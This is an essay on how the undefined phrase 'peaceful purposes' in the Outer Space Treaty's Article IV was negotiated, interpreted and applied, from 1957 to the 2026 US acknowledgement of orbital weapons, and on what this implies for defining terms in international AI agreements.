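# "Peaceful purposes" in the Outer Space Treaty as a lesson for defining AI terms

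## What the treaty says and what its negotiators meant

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the founding agreement of international space law, reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes" but never defines the phrase. Some writers on AI policy argue that this omission let states do what the treaty seemed to forbid, and that rules for AI should therefore define their terms.

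The treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and came into force that October. By June 2024 it had 115 parties, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*. It opens space to exploration by every country, rules out national claims to territory there, and makes states liable for the damage their space activities cause. Its main arms control provisions are in Article IV, which is short. Governments were arguing about the word "peaceful" before anyone signed.

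On the non-military reading, "peaceful" excludes every military use. On the non-aggressive reading, it excludes only uses that break the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force. The non-military reading therefore rules out both the militarization and the weaponization of space, while the non-aggressive reading rules out neither as such. Militarization means using space to support armed forces, for example with satellites that photograph airfields or help ships to navigate. Weaponization is narrower and means placing weapons in space, so a region can be militarized without containing any weapons.

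### The text of Article IV

The article's two paragraphs cover different places. In paragraph 1, the parties agree not to put nuclear weapons or "any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" into orbit around the Earth, install them on celestial bodies, or station them in space in any other way. This ban applies everywhere in space, but only to that class of weapon. The treaty does not define "weapons of mass destruction" either, as the Arms Control Association notes, though people commonly take the term to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Paragraph 1 does not prohibit a state from firing a ballistic missile through space at a target on Earth.

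Paragraph 2 applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies, which states must use "exclusively for peaceful purposes". NTI, a nuclear-security non-profit, has posted the full text as *Outer Space Treaty*. The paragraph prohibits military bases, installations and fortifications on celestial bodies, as well as military manoeuvres and the testing of any type of weapon. States may still use military personnel for scientific research or other peaceful purposes, and any equipment or facility that peaceful exploration requires.

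So the paragraph with the famous phrase does not cover open space, meaning orbit and the rest of the space between celestial bodies, but two other parts of the treaty do. The preamble recognizes a common interest in using outer space "for peaceful purposes", without the word "exclusively". *The "Peaceful Use" of Outer Space?* (Grunert, 2021), written by a US Air Force lawyer in a personal capacity, points out that a preamble helps in interpreting the articles but imposes no duty of its own. Article III does impose one, requiring states to act in space in accordance with international law, including the UN Charter (text reproduced on the website of the FAA, the US aviation regulator).

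Four activities show how these pieces fit together.

| Activity | "Peaceful" on the non-military reading? | "Peaceful" on the non-aggressive reading? | Does the "exclusively peaceful" clause apply there? | Specific rule in Article IV | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spy satellite in Earth orbit | No | Yes | No | None | Lawful on both readings |
| A conventional weapon in Earth orbit | No | Yes, unless its owner attacks or threatens with it | No | None; paragraph 1 covers only weapons of mass destruction | Lawful to station on both readings |
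| A weapons test on the Moon | No | Yes, if it threatens nobody | Yes | Paragraph 2 forbids it | Unlawful on both readings |
| A soldier doing science on the Moon | Yes, because the purpose is scientific | Yes | Yes | Paragraph 2 permits it | Lawful on both readings |

None of the four results depends on the word "peaceful". The clause doesn't cover open space, where the spy satellite and the orbital weapon operate, and express rules decide the two cases on the Moon. If the clause did cover open space, both the satellite and the weapon would be unlawful on one reading of "peaceful" and lawful on the other, and the missing definition would matter a great deal.

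Under the treaty's text, the meaning of "peaceful" decides only the few cases on celestial bodies that the express rules leave open. Suppose a soldier on the Moon uses a portable telescope to track another country's satellites for an air force at home. This is military but threatens nobody, and it does not obviously involve a base, an installation, a weapons test or a manoeuvre. The treaty forbids it if "peaceful" means "non-military" but allows it if the word means "non-aggressive".

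Some analysts would contest the two orbital rows. The Arms Control Association mentions a view that the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes amount to a ban on all weapons in space. Others rely on customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states consistently follow them as law, whatever a treaty says. Both arguments depend on an obligation outside the words of Article IV. The negotiating record shows that the article's drafters knowingly left open space out of paragraph 2.

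### How the American meaning changed

The phrase "peaceful purposes" entered space diplomacy as an American proposal to keep armed forces out of space. On 10 October 1957, less than a week after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the US representative at the UN, Henry Cabot Lodge, called for an international inspection system to ensure that launches served only peaceful and scientific purposes. He added that the United States would join without waiting for agreement on other disarmament questions. Grunert thinks the offer was sincere and meant complete demilitarization.

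President Eisenhower repeated the idea in a letter of 12 January 1958 to the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin. According to *Mitigating International Norms Through Contestation* (Persoz, 2023), which traces the phrase through diplomatic documents, Eisenhower proposed that states use outer space only for peaceful purposes. His example of what should stop was both countries' testing of missiles "designed for military purposes" in space, so by "peaceful" he very probably meant non-military.

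The Soviet Union responded on 15 March 1958 with a proposal to ban the use of "cosmic space for military purposes" and, in the same package, to eliminate foreign military bases, which the United States relied on. Persoz reads this linkage as bargaining, since the Soviet Union appeared to be ahead in rockets and would not give up that advantage without something in return. The General Assembly's committee on disarmament and security debated the item that November. The United Nations' *First Committee, 983rd Meeting* (1958) records that one delegate who favoured the Soviet proposal went further, arguing that rockets could carry nuclear warheads, so keeping space free of military use required states to destroy their atomic and hydrogen weapons.

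The wording proposed in 1958 was unambiguous, since a ban on using space "for military purposes" is hard to read as a ban on aggressive uses alone. The two governments failed to agree because each wanted something different in return for the ban, and clearer wording would not have changed that.

Reconnaissance satellites then changed what Washington wanted. Sputnik had convinced many American officials that the Soviet Union could hit the United States with long-range missiles, and satellite photographs could show how many missiles there were. A ban on all military uses would have outlawed the satellites that took them. But the United States also wanted other countries to leave its satellites alone, and it valued its reputation as the defender of a peaceful space. Openly dropping the principle would have put both at risk. Reinterpreting "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" preserved the principle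 and made reconnaissance satellites lawful under it. Persoz and Grunert, who disagree about much else, give essentially the same explanation.

In its 1959 policy on outer space, which Grunert cites, the Eisenhower administration ordered a study of the phrase "peaceful uses of outer space", with the aim of defining it "in a manner that would best serve the interests" of the United States. The administration also observed that peaceful use did not necessarily exclude military applications. So at least one government had noticed, eight years before the treaty, that the phrase lacked a definition.

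The shift was uneven in public. Addressing the General Assembly in September 1960, Eisenhower offered Antarctica, which states had just closed to military preparations, as a model for space, but he made a narrower proposal that states should not engage in "warlike activities" on celestial bodies. Persoz reports that British and Canadian leaders nonetheless took him to mean a ban on military purposes. A year later, President Kennedy listed extending the UN Charter to space and reserving space for peaceful use as separate proposals, which suggests he did not regard them as the same thing.

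On 3 December 1962, Senator Albert Gore Sr. explicitly told the First Committee that peaceful meant "non-aggressive and beneficial". He argued that, until general disarmament, a space activity should be judged by whether it was consistent with the UN Charter, not by whether it was military, because there was "no workable dividing-line between military and non-military uses of space". The same rocket can launch a research probe or a warhead. A US delegate repeated the definition in 1965, adding that the American programme, though mostly civilian, could not have managed without military components and personnel.

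Persoz describes this as a discreet change, recorded only in specialized forums, and doubts how much allied governments knew about it. Other states seem to have had more notice than that suggests. Both statements were made in the First Committee, where every UN member has a seat, and in 1966 at least two delegations complained about the American definition in terms that show they fully understood it.

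Most other governments wanted something stronger. The General Assembly's 1963 declaration of legal principles for space, the treaty's forerunner, mentioned peaceful purposes only in its preamble, and several delegations said they regretted this. By 1964, on Persoz's count, ten delegations had asked for a binding rule covering the whole of space. One of them, the United Arab Republic (now Egypt), spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, which added the support of 47 countries.

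### The negotiation of 1966

By 1966 both superpowers expected to land people on the Moon, and neither knew which would get there first. President Johnson called for a treaty on 7 May. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 30 May with four principles. They included that states should use celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and build no military bases or installations on them. Each government submitted a full draft on 16 June.

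The American draft, in the United Nations' *Draft Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* (1966), covered only celestial bodies. Its Article 9 reserved them "for peaceful purposes only", prohibited activities such as fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests, and allowed military personnel, facilities and equipment for peaceful ends. Most of the Soviet draft applied to all of space, and the Americans accepted this wider scope in the talks at Geneva that summer. But from the start, both drafts limited the duty of peaceful use to celestial bodies.

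Article 11 of the American draft would also have let any party take a dispute about interpretation to the International Court of Justice. Romania's delegate objected that rules of substance had never needed such provisions and suggested a separate, optional protocol for countries that wanted a court. The final treaty has no such provision. That omission may have mattered as much as the lack of a definition of "peaceful", because each party interprets the phrase for itself and nobody has authority to correct it.

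Countries without space programmes objected repeatedly that the clause did not cover outer space as a whole. At the closing Geneva meeting on 4 August, India, Japan, Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Iran all asked for it to be widened, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-First Meeting* (1966). India's delegate, Krishna Rao, warned that the treaty would otherwise be "meaningless". He said that because the article left out the words "outer space", a reader could infer a "legal licence" for non-peaceful uses there, contrary to India's understanding of customary law.

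The Soviet Union dismissed an Argentine proposal to reserve all of space for peaceful purposes, and a similar Indian proposal also failed. The Soviet delegate said that "the use of outer space for exclusively peaceful purposes" would have to wait until after the treaty. *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967), a history by two NASA lawyers, explains why. Everyone knew that both superpowers had already launched military satellites, and a ban on these would have drawn the talks into the stalled disarmament negotiations. Leaving open space out of the peaceful-purposes rule was the quickest way to get a treaty.

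The clause covers only celestial bodies because the two states with military satellites wanted that limit, and this is the most important fact in the record for the claim about AI definitions. Persoz also infers that the superpowers kept the clause narrow because other states were likely to read "peaceful" as non-military. If she is right, defining the word that way in the treaty would have made the superpowers more determined to keep the clause from covering orbit.

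Two delegations attacked the American definition. Persoz reports that Hungary, at a meeting before 4 August, asked the negotiators to define "peaceful" because "some authorities in the United States" took it to mean non-aggressive, which Hungary called improper. According to the United Nations record, Hungary raised the point again on 4 August and called the American position on peaceful use "inconsistent". The negotiators did not take up the request. On 17 December, in the First Committee, India complained that the treaty allowed military personnel and equipment on celestial bodies while others were insisting that "peaceful" meant "merely 'non-aggressive'". The United Nations' *First Committee, 1493rd Meeting* (1966) does not identify who was insisting. Persoz finds no American statement to that effect on the record of the treaty negotiations, so the Indian delegate may have had in mind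 private conversations or the speeches of 1962 and 1965.

India voted for the treaty anyway two days later, when the General Assembly approved it unanimously. Hungary's request was the closest the negotiators came to a definition. It shows that the gap was not an oversight and that states signed the treaty knowing they disagreed about the word.

The negotiators did bargain hard over a related issue, military equipment. The Soviet delegate wanted to ban it from celestial bodies, arguing that anything less would open a loophole in one of the treaty's most fundamental provisions. The Americans answered that the rockets carrying astronauts had come out of military research. Britain's delegate said that a device's military origin should not rule it out for uses "apparent to all as peaceful purposes". In the end the United States accepted "installations", a word it had thought too vague, in the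 list of bans, and the Soviet Union accepted the sentence permitting any equipment necessary for peaceful exploration. On this issue the negotiators worked out which cases worried them and wrote a rule for each, which they would not do for "peaceful" itself.

### Testing the two readings

Lawyers interpret a treaty first by the ordinary meaning of its words in their context, but the ordinary meaning of "peaceful" is ambiguous. A military satellite that takes photographs is peaceful in the sense that it hurts nobody, but not in the sense of being non-military. The word "exclusively" suggests that a partly peaceful purpose is not enough, but it does not settle which purposes count as peaceful.

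The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is more informative, because both superpowers drew on it in their drafts and held it up as their model. Its Article I, which Dembling and Arons quote in full, reserves Antarctica "for peaceful purposes only" and in the next sentence prohibits "any measures of a military nature", such as bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. This supports the non-military reading, because the same governments had used nearly the same phrase a few years earlier and had come close to defining it as excluding military measures.

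The comparison with the Antarctic Treaty can also support the non-aggressive reading. The American draft of June 1966 follows the Antarctic article closely but omits the words "of a military nature", prohibiting "any activities such as" fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests. The final text also drops "such as", leaving a plain list. Supporters of the non-aggressive reading can argue that the drafters had a general ban on military measures in front of them and did not copy it. Nothing in the published record explains the omission, so neither side can rely on it heavily.

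The best textual argument rests on the UN Charter and favours the non-military reading. Article III already applies the Charter to everything states do in space. If "peaceful" means only "consistent with the Charter", the opening sentence of paragraph 2 adds nothing to Article III, and the delegations that fought to extend it to open space were seeking a rule they already had. Persoz makes this point about the superpowers, which would have had no reason to keep the clause out of open space if it required no more than the Charter did. Sweden's delegate made the same distinction in December 1966, observing that Article IV did not fully demilitarize space but that Charter obligations still applied there. A defender of the other reading can fairly reply that treaties often repeat themselves, and that the list of bans gives paragraph 2 a purpose even if its opening sentence is redundant. But that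 is a less natural way to read the paragraph.

Persoz concludes from this that in 1967 the good-faith interpretation of "peaceful" was non-military. She cites the Soviet Union, France, Belgium and the United Arab Republic, all of which described the clause as a ban on military use or militarization. UN records show that even Australia, an American ally, spoke at Geneva of the agreement "to demilitarize the moon and celestial bodies" and listed demilitarization among the American proposals it supported. Dembling and Arons, two NASA lawyers writing in 1967, one of them the agency's general counsel, applied a stricter standard on the Moon than in orbit. In their view, Article III limits military uses of open space to non-aggressive purposes, while on a celestial body even an item of military equipment appears to be prohibited unless a state can show that it will serve solely peaceful exploration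 or use.

Grunert, writing two years before Persoz, reads the history differently. He argues that the United States had settled its position before drafting began and negotiated on that basis, and that Article III gives the non-aggressive interpretation "significant support". Most of his case concerns open space, where he finds no binding duty of peaceful use, and the text supports this reading. He says much less about what "peaceful" requires on the Moon. He also concedes that the American definition is so broad that it doesn't meaningfully constrain what the United States does in space.

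Persoz's conclusion seems right about what most delegations understood, but somewhat too strong about what the parties agreed. One of the treaty's two principal drafters had twice announced a different meaning in front of the whole UN membership, and nobody made it retract. The text and the record favor the non-military reading for celestial bodies, but they don't settle the question. Specialists still describe the legal position in incompatible ways. In *Peaceful Purposes*, a set of short notes by Cesari, Blount and Salmeri from the International Institute of Space Law, Antonino Salmeri reports "universal agreement" that Article IV outlaws all military activity on celestial bodies, including defensive activity. A few paragraphs earlier, PJ Blount calls peaceful purposes one of the most contested norms in space law, though he is referring to the wider principle as well as the clause about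 the Moon.

Persoz lists ten early authorities who supported the non-military reading, from Philip Jessup and Howard Taubenfeld in 1959 to Manfred Lachs, who chaired the 1966 talks. More recent writers, including Michael Schmitt and Stephan Hobe, mostly prefer the non-aggressive reading. Persoz argues that these newer writers rely on state practice, meaning what governments have done and said under the treaty since 1967, and give too little weight to the text and the context in which states agreed to it.

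## What states did in space

Much of this practice is older than the treaty. In 1960 the United States launched its first successful Corona satellite, part of a secret programme to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit. Persoz quotes the historian Sean Kalic as saying that by then "space had become militarized". According to Hobe (2015), in *The Meaning of Peaceful Purposes in Article IV*, American officials were indicating as early as 1955 that a reconnaissance satellite would count as peaceful. If he is right, the American position was ambiguous even while Eisenhower was offering to keep military activity out of space. The Soviet Union was no more consistent. Its diplomats equated "peaceful" with "non-military" while their government flew military satellites and presented them as scientific research.

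American senators knew that the treaty left orbit open to military use. At hearings in March 1967, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the treaty would probably lead the United States to double its military efforts in space. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, he reasoned that the armed forces would need more reconnaissance to check Soviet compliance, and more research on anti-satellite weapons because the treaty still permitted conventional weapons in space. The Senate approved the treaty the following month by 88 votes to none.

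### A weapon that stopped short of a full orbit

Two days before the signing ceremony, the Soviet Union carried out the first fully successful test of its fractional orbital bombardment system. This was a heavy missile designed to send a nuclear warhead into orbit, then fire braking rockets to bring it down before it had circled the Earth once. It could approach the United States from the south, over Antarctica, avoiding the early-warning radars in Alaska and Greenland.

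Article IV prohibits placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth" but does not define an orbit. In November 1967 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that the Soviet system broke no rule because it did not make a complete orbit. Some officials at the State Department and NASA thought the system was a clear violation. Their view has some basis in physics, since an object that needs braking rockets to come down is already in orbit, however briefly it stays there.

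The National Security Council made a better argument, that Article IV was not meant to cover long-range missiles, or weapons like this one that would presumably carry warheads only in wartime. The relevant paragraph forbids putting objects that carry nuclear weapons into orbit, and an unarmed test vehicle carries none. The US government also had policy reasons to prefer this reading. McNamara considered the system less accurate than ordinary missiles, and Spurgeon Keeny, a council official, warned that accusations the government could not prove would "degrade the Treaty in the eyes of the world". So even the more specific paragraph of Article IV contained an undefined term, and within a year of signature the government with the most reason to object chose to read that term narrowly.

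### From the Moon Agreement to the Russian and Chinese draft

States repeated the phrase "peaceful purposes" in the Moon Agreement of 1979, a follow-up treaty on celestial bodies, without defining it. On signing in January 1980, France declared that the relevant article could only be a reaffirmation of the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force. In 1966 the French delegate had called the equivalent rule a "prohibition of militarization", so France's position had changed. The declaration is unusually good evidence for the non-aggressive reading because it concerns celestial bodies, where the phrase is binding.

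No government objected to the declaration. Silence can count as acceptance in international law, but Persoz doubts that it does here. Few states had space programmes, those still interested in the agreement were arguing about lunar resources, and only 18 states had ratified it by 2022. She also thinks the French government would hardly have needed to make the declaration in 1979 unless it still expected others to take "peaceful" as non-military.

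American policy documents did more to spread the non-aggressive reading. From Reagan's presidency onwards, national space policies committed the United States to the peaceful use of space, and those of 1988, 1996, 2006 and 2010 counted national security activities as peaceful. The 2010 policy says that the phrase allows "national and homeland security activities". None of these policies distinguishes the binding rule for the Moon and other celestial bodies from the general aspiration for the rest of space, including orbit, and they give both the weaker meaning.

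Meanwhile armed forces came to depend on satellites in battle. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition used satellite navigation, communications and images against Iraq. A writer quoted by Persoz called this a "quantum leap" in reliance on satellites. It militarized space without weaponizing it, and was easily compatible with reading "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" because the Security Council had authorized the war.

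Dependence on satellites also made them worth attacking. In 2001 an American commission warned of a "Space Pearl Harbor", and a year later US military doctrine allowed for denying an adversary "freedom of action in space".

Russia and China proposed a treaty in 2008 that would ban placing any weapon in space, and proposed a revised version in 2014. More than 50 states had attended the preparatory talks. According to the records, "peaceful purposes" included "non-aggressive" military use and appropriate defence activities for national security. Some of the discussion suggested an intermediate meaning that allowed military satellites in space but no weapons. By then delegates had largely stopped distinguishing celestial bodies from open space, and Persoz finds only a Canadian statement that still did.

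In the text that Hobe reproduces, the two governments define their main term, a "weapon in outer space", as any space object produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt things in space, on the Earth's surface or in the air. The United States still would not join, and American officials objected that another term in the draft, "use of force", was "unclear" when applied to space. The definition of a weapon depends on what an object was built or converted to do, so a repair satellite capable of wrecking nearby satellites would probably fall outside it.

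### How satellite operators applied the phrase

The 1973 agreement of Intelsat, an intergovernmental operator of communications satellites, did not use the phrase "peaceful purposes". Gantt (2003), in *The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/"Peaceful Uses"*, reports that the agreement excluded "military purposes" only from a category of specialized services, and that Intelsat's ordinary telephone and data service carried military traffic. Eutelsat, a European operator, followed the same pattern. Gantt counts both as support for the non-aggressive reading, but an agreement that does not use the phrase is weak evidence of what the phrase means.

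Inmarsat is a better test. Governments set it up in 1979 to provide satellite communications for ships, and its convention required it to "act exclusively for peaceful purposes", almost the same words as in the Outer Space Treaty. Auckenthaler, Inmarsat's general counsel, described how it had applied the phrase in *Recent Developments at Inmarsat* (1995). At first, a ship involved in armed conflict could use the system only for distress and safety calls and other humanitarian purposes. By 1995 Inmarsat had reinterpreted the phrase to let peacekeeping and "peace-making" forces acting under the Security Council use the system, even if they had to fight to accomplish their mission.

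Neither policy matches either reading. A non-military rule would have excluded warships even in peacetime, and Inmarsat apparently did not exclude them. A non-aggressive rule would have admitted a navy defending its country against attack, which the UN Charter allows, but both policies excluded such a navy from ordinary use. The lawyers excluded forces taking part in armed conflict and later made an exception for those with UN backing.

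Inmarsat worked for sixteen years with a usable rule even though "peaceful purposes" was undefined. Unlike the Outer Space Treaty, it had staff who had to apply the words to particular ships, and an assembly of member governments that reviewed whether its activities were consistent with the convention.

Late in the negotiations for their 1988 agreement, the partners in the International Space Station found that they could not agree on the scope of "peaceful purposes". As Gantt explains, they let each partner judge the use of the modules it supplied, so NASA decides under American law what is peaceful in the American module. Because this left the meaning of the term open, one partner can in principle permit an experiment in its module that another would refuse in its own.

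### From China's missile test to American weapons in orbit

In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. Persoz presents the test as a response to the American doctrine of dominance in space. The test left a lot of debris, but Hobe reports that lawyers commonly consider such tests lawful because nobody questioned their legality when the superpowers carried them out in the 1980s. Even the draft treaty that China and Russia proposed a year later would probably have allowed the test, because the missile was launched from the ground and hit China's own satellite.

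In April 2022 the United States pledged to conduct no more tests of this kind, in which a missile fired from Earth hits a satellite. That December the General Assembly called on all states not to conduct such tests, and China and Russia voted against the resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). The American pledge doesn't depend on the word "peaceful". It covers one type of test that other countries can observe, and leaves the United States free to keep its weapons and develop other types.

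American officials accused Russia in early 2024 of developing a nuclear weapon for use in space. Article IV would forbid Russia from stationing such a weapon there, but not from developing one on the ground. In April the United States and Japan proposed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the treaty, but Russia vetoed it and China abstained.

On 14 September 2026 the United States acknowledged for the first time that it had weapons in space. Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, told a conference that it had "on-orbit space control weapons capable of defending the joint force". He did not say whether they would strike other satellites or interfere with them electronically. Aviation Week's *U.S. Puts Its Orbital Weapons On The Record* (2026) calls them "coorbital", a term for weapons that are in orbit like their targets. The next day General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space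 Force, said they could defend American forces "against space-enabled attacks". The Arms Control Association infers that the Pentagon might use them both to protect its own satellites and to disable those that support an enemy's operations on Earth.

The Arms Control Association notes that deploying these weapons does not violate Article IV unless they are weapons of mass destruction. The space lawyer Ivan Vlasic had already classified deploying anti-satellite weapons as lawful in 1991, though he included it in a long list of things that states ought to ban. His classification, which Hobe follows, puts hostile damage to another country's satellite among the prohibited acts, so firing one of the American weapons would need a separate justification, presumably self-defence.

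News coverage has sometimes missed that the treaty limit to peaceful purposes covers the Moon but not orbit. The Associated Press' *U.S. acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (2026), for example, describes space as "long agreed in treaties to be used for only peaceful purposes".

Russia and China both protested. The Straits Times' *Russia says US acknowledgement of orbital arms ignores space conflict consequences* (2026) quotes Maria Zakharova, the Russian Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, accusing Washington of ignoring "the catastrophic consequences for humanity of any armed conflict in orbit". She called the charge that Russia was developing anti-satellite weapons "absurd", and said the Western campaign against missile tests was hypocritical because it did not affect weapons the United States already had. But she did not accuse the United States of breaking the treaty.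 She said Russia would bring resolutions to the General Assembly in October, including one on barring weapons from space. This suggests that Moscow does not think the existing rules are enough.

China warned against turning space into a "battlefield", according to CBS News' *U.S. confirms for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (2026). Experts interviewed for Novelly's *US military has 'on-orbit' space weapons, Air Force Secretary reveals* (2026) thought that the US acknowledgement of its weapons in orbit might lead China and Russia to act more openly. In October, PBS News' *Some nations have deployed space weapons. Here's what issues are worrying experts* (2026) reported that experts wanted the treaty updated.

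### What caused the militarization of space

The American Corona spy satellites were taking photographs seven years before the treaty existed, so its failure to define "peaceful" does not explain why states militarized space. Defining the word alone would not have affected the satellites and weapons either, because they are in open space, and the treaty requires "peaceful purposes" only on the Moon and other celestial bodies.

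The clause's restriction to celestial bodies explains more. It is why neither the satellites of the Gulf War nor the weapons that Meink announced violate Article IV. But a wider clause would probably not have kept armed forces out of orbit, because the superpowers could have called their satellites non-aggressive if "peaceful" were left undefined, and would probably have refused to sign if it were defined as non-military. Hobe believes that the superpowers rejected India's proposal to widen the clause because neither wanted a final definition that might limit what it did later. On that account, the same military interests led to both the narrow scope and the missing definition.

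Those interests are the best explanation of the three. They existed before the treaty, shaped its text, and persisted afterwards. Persoz describes the mechanism as a security dilemma, in which one state arms itself out of fear and others feel less safe, so they arm themselves too. China's 2007 test fits this pattern well.

The vague wording may have had a smaller effect. Persoz argues that the quiet American reinterpretation weakened the norm without provoking the argument that an open rejection would have caused, and that other states then found it easier to follow. This plausibly explains why militarization met so little diplomatic opposition. But in her own account, fear of attack came before the new interpretation, and her argument doesn't show that any government launched a satellite or tested a weapon that it would otherwise have given up.

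The treaty's ban on weapons of mass destruction is specific and covers all of space. No state is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit, and governments do not defend doing so as lawful. States profess the principle of "peaceful purposes" too, but they adjust its meaning to suit what they are doing. This is some evidence that specific rules work better than broad principles.

However, one rule was also much easier to obey than the other. Cyrus Vance, a senior official in the Johnson administration, told senators in 1967 that the Soviet Union could secretly put a few nuclear weapons into orbit, but that so few would not be a significant threat. Missiles on land and in submarines were more effective and cheaper. But giving up reconnaissance satellites would have been a real sacrifice. *The Province of All Mankind* reports that many scholars think the superpowers would never have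 signed if weapons in space had been practical. It quotes the historian Walter McDougall, who judged the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping space free of weapons. Another historian, Hal Brands, views it more favorably, crediting it with helping to make later, more ambitious arms control agreements possible.

The evidence from the Moon has the same problem. No state has built a military base there, which paragraph 2 expressly forbids, but the *Chicago Tribune* observed at the time that there was "nothing to gain" from one. The record is consistent with the view that precise bans restrain states, but states may have complied simply because they hardly wanted a base.

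### Whether practice settles the meaning

Hobe argues that state practice has settled what "peaceful" means. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires lawyers to consider how states have behaved under a treaty alongside its text and context, and its rules of interpretation also apply to older treaties as customary law. Hobe finds the text and context of the Outer Space Treaty ambiguous, so he relies heavily on practice. He concentrates on the leading space powers because the International Court of Justice has treated the practice of the states most affected by a rule as the most relevant. All of them use space for military purposes. He writes that one may regret the reading of "peaceful" as "non-aggressive", but that it is "indisputable" in view of what states do.

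Persoz replies that this lets the strongest states rewrite a rule by acting against it. A government that adopts a permissive interpretation because it fears a rival is not giving an honest opinion about the law, and neither are governments that copy it for protection. She would still count such practice but give it less weight than the treaty's text and context. She cites the UN's International Law Commission for the principle that later practice is not conclusive in itself.

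She also expects the rule to keep weakening. If "peaceful" means only that states must obey the UN Charter, they can loosen the rule further by reinterpreting "force" or "self-defence". Her example is France's 2019 space defence strategy, which foresaw lasers on satellites for use against spacecraft that come too close. A close approach is unfriendly, but it is not obviously an armed attack, which is what normally justifies self-defence. When a UN working group on space threats reviewed the existing law in 2022, the chair's summary did not contain the word "peaceful".

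Hobe's conclusion is too strong for celestial bodies. The Vienna Convention refers to practice "in the application of the treaty", and the peaceful-purposes clause has no force in orbit, so launching a spy satellite does not apply it. The remaining evidence is mostly statements, such as France's declaration, the American space policies and the records of the talks on the draft treaty. These show that states with space programmes have moved towards the non-aggressive reading, but not that all the parties agree.

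Persoz's test, which discounts practice that arises from fear, is hard to use because almost everything states do about weapons has a security motive. By her account, the United States first proposed a non-military rule because it feared the Soviet lead in rockets, so the test would also discount the origin of the reading she prefers. A more workable test would be to count only conduct in places where the clause applies, and check whether the other parties accepted it. That leaves very little to count, since no state is known to have used the Moon for military purposes.

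## How the treaty is used in arguments about AI rules

Writers on AI tend to treat the Outer Space Treaty as an achievement to copy. In *Lessons from history*, Harding (2020) cited it as evidence that rival powers can agree on rules for a technology whose future is uncertain. Harding, then a DeepMind researcher and a fellow at Cambridge, was starting a comparison of cases that included IVF and the early internet. She stressed that the superpowers reached agreement at a time at least as dangerous as her own. She admitted that the treaty's drafters had not foreseen private space companies or the build-up of debris, but she thought its limits were "a feature and not a flaw". Because governments accepted an incomplete agreement, they had a framework before anyone walked on the Moon.

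Harding doesn't discuss "peaceful purposes", and her argument doesn't depend on the phrase being clear. The negotiating record is a bigger problem for her argument. One reason the superpowers agreed quickly is that they left orbit, where both already had military satellites, out of the peaceful-purposes clause. An AI treaty negotiated the same way would leave out whatever the leading countries were already doing.

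An article in Quartz about Harding's proposal also praised the treaty's wording, contrasting its "firm" text with "mushy" statements of AI ethics, such as the OECD's principle that AI should benefit people and the planet. Its example of firm text was the ban on military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on celestial bodies. In Article IV, that ban directly follows the sentence containing "peaceful purposes", so the same paragraph can illustrate either firm or loose drafting. The article also said the treaty aimed to stop military use of celestial bodies, apparently without mentioning that lawyers dispute this.

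People who work on AI risk disagree about whether the treaty succeeded. In one online exchange about autonomous weapons, a supporter of regulating them cited the treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as agreements that had made the world more stable without harming industry. A critic replied that the treaty was too ambiguous and too weakly binding to last, and that legal experts the critic had interviewed agreed. The critic conceded that it had probably helped to demilitarize space. When someone else blamed governments for failing to update the treaty, the critic answered that anyone writing a law should expect this failure.

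Both sides gave the treaty too much credit for demilitarization, since armed forces were using orbit before 1967 and never stopped. But the critic's last point is good and applies strongly to AI. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) expects any standard for AI to need revisiting within a year or two.

The space treaty is a minor precedent in this literature. More detailed work on AI agreements usually starts from nuclear weapons. For example, the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedent for its central promise. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from five arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sensitive exports. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier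 AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys treaties ranging from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. Neither of these two papers includes the space treaty.

### A warning that few people have published

Few published works argue that "peaceful purposes" shows why AI rules must define their terms. The closest is Koskina (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and International Space Law*, which is about AI on satellites and other spacecraft. Koskina writes that the treaty made space a domain for "peaceful purposes", "although this fundamental concept was never clearly defined".

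Most of the article concerns other gaps. The space treaties regulate "space objects", which they describe by physical features such as component parts and launch vehicles, so it is unclear whether an AI system counts as one. States also disagree about whether a "space weapon" is any device capable of combat in orbit or only one designed for it. AI makes this harder to settle because the same software can steer a satellite away from debris or towards an enemy's satellite.

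Koskina proposes avoiding the disputes with a treaty that bans harmful results, listed in an annex, rather than with better definitions. Examples include creating debris, enabling lethal signal jamming and operating uncontrolled AI systems in orbit. As a precedent, Koskina cites Article IV's ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit, which works without defining those weapons. The article also cites the Montreal Protocol, which lists the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Kyoto Protocol, which limits countries' emissions of listed greenhouse gases.

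The environmental agreements are the better precedents, but they dealt with substances that scientists can identify exactly. Debris is similar, since other countries can track it. An "uncontrolled" AI system can't be identified in the same way, so negotiators would have to define the term or leave the kind of gap that the Outer Space Treaty left in 1967. Koskina also wants to ban technologies that could produce the listed harms, whatever their users intend. That would revive the argument about dual-use devices.

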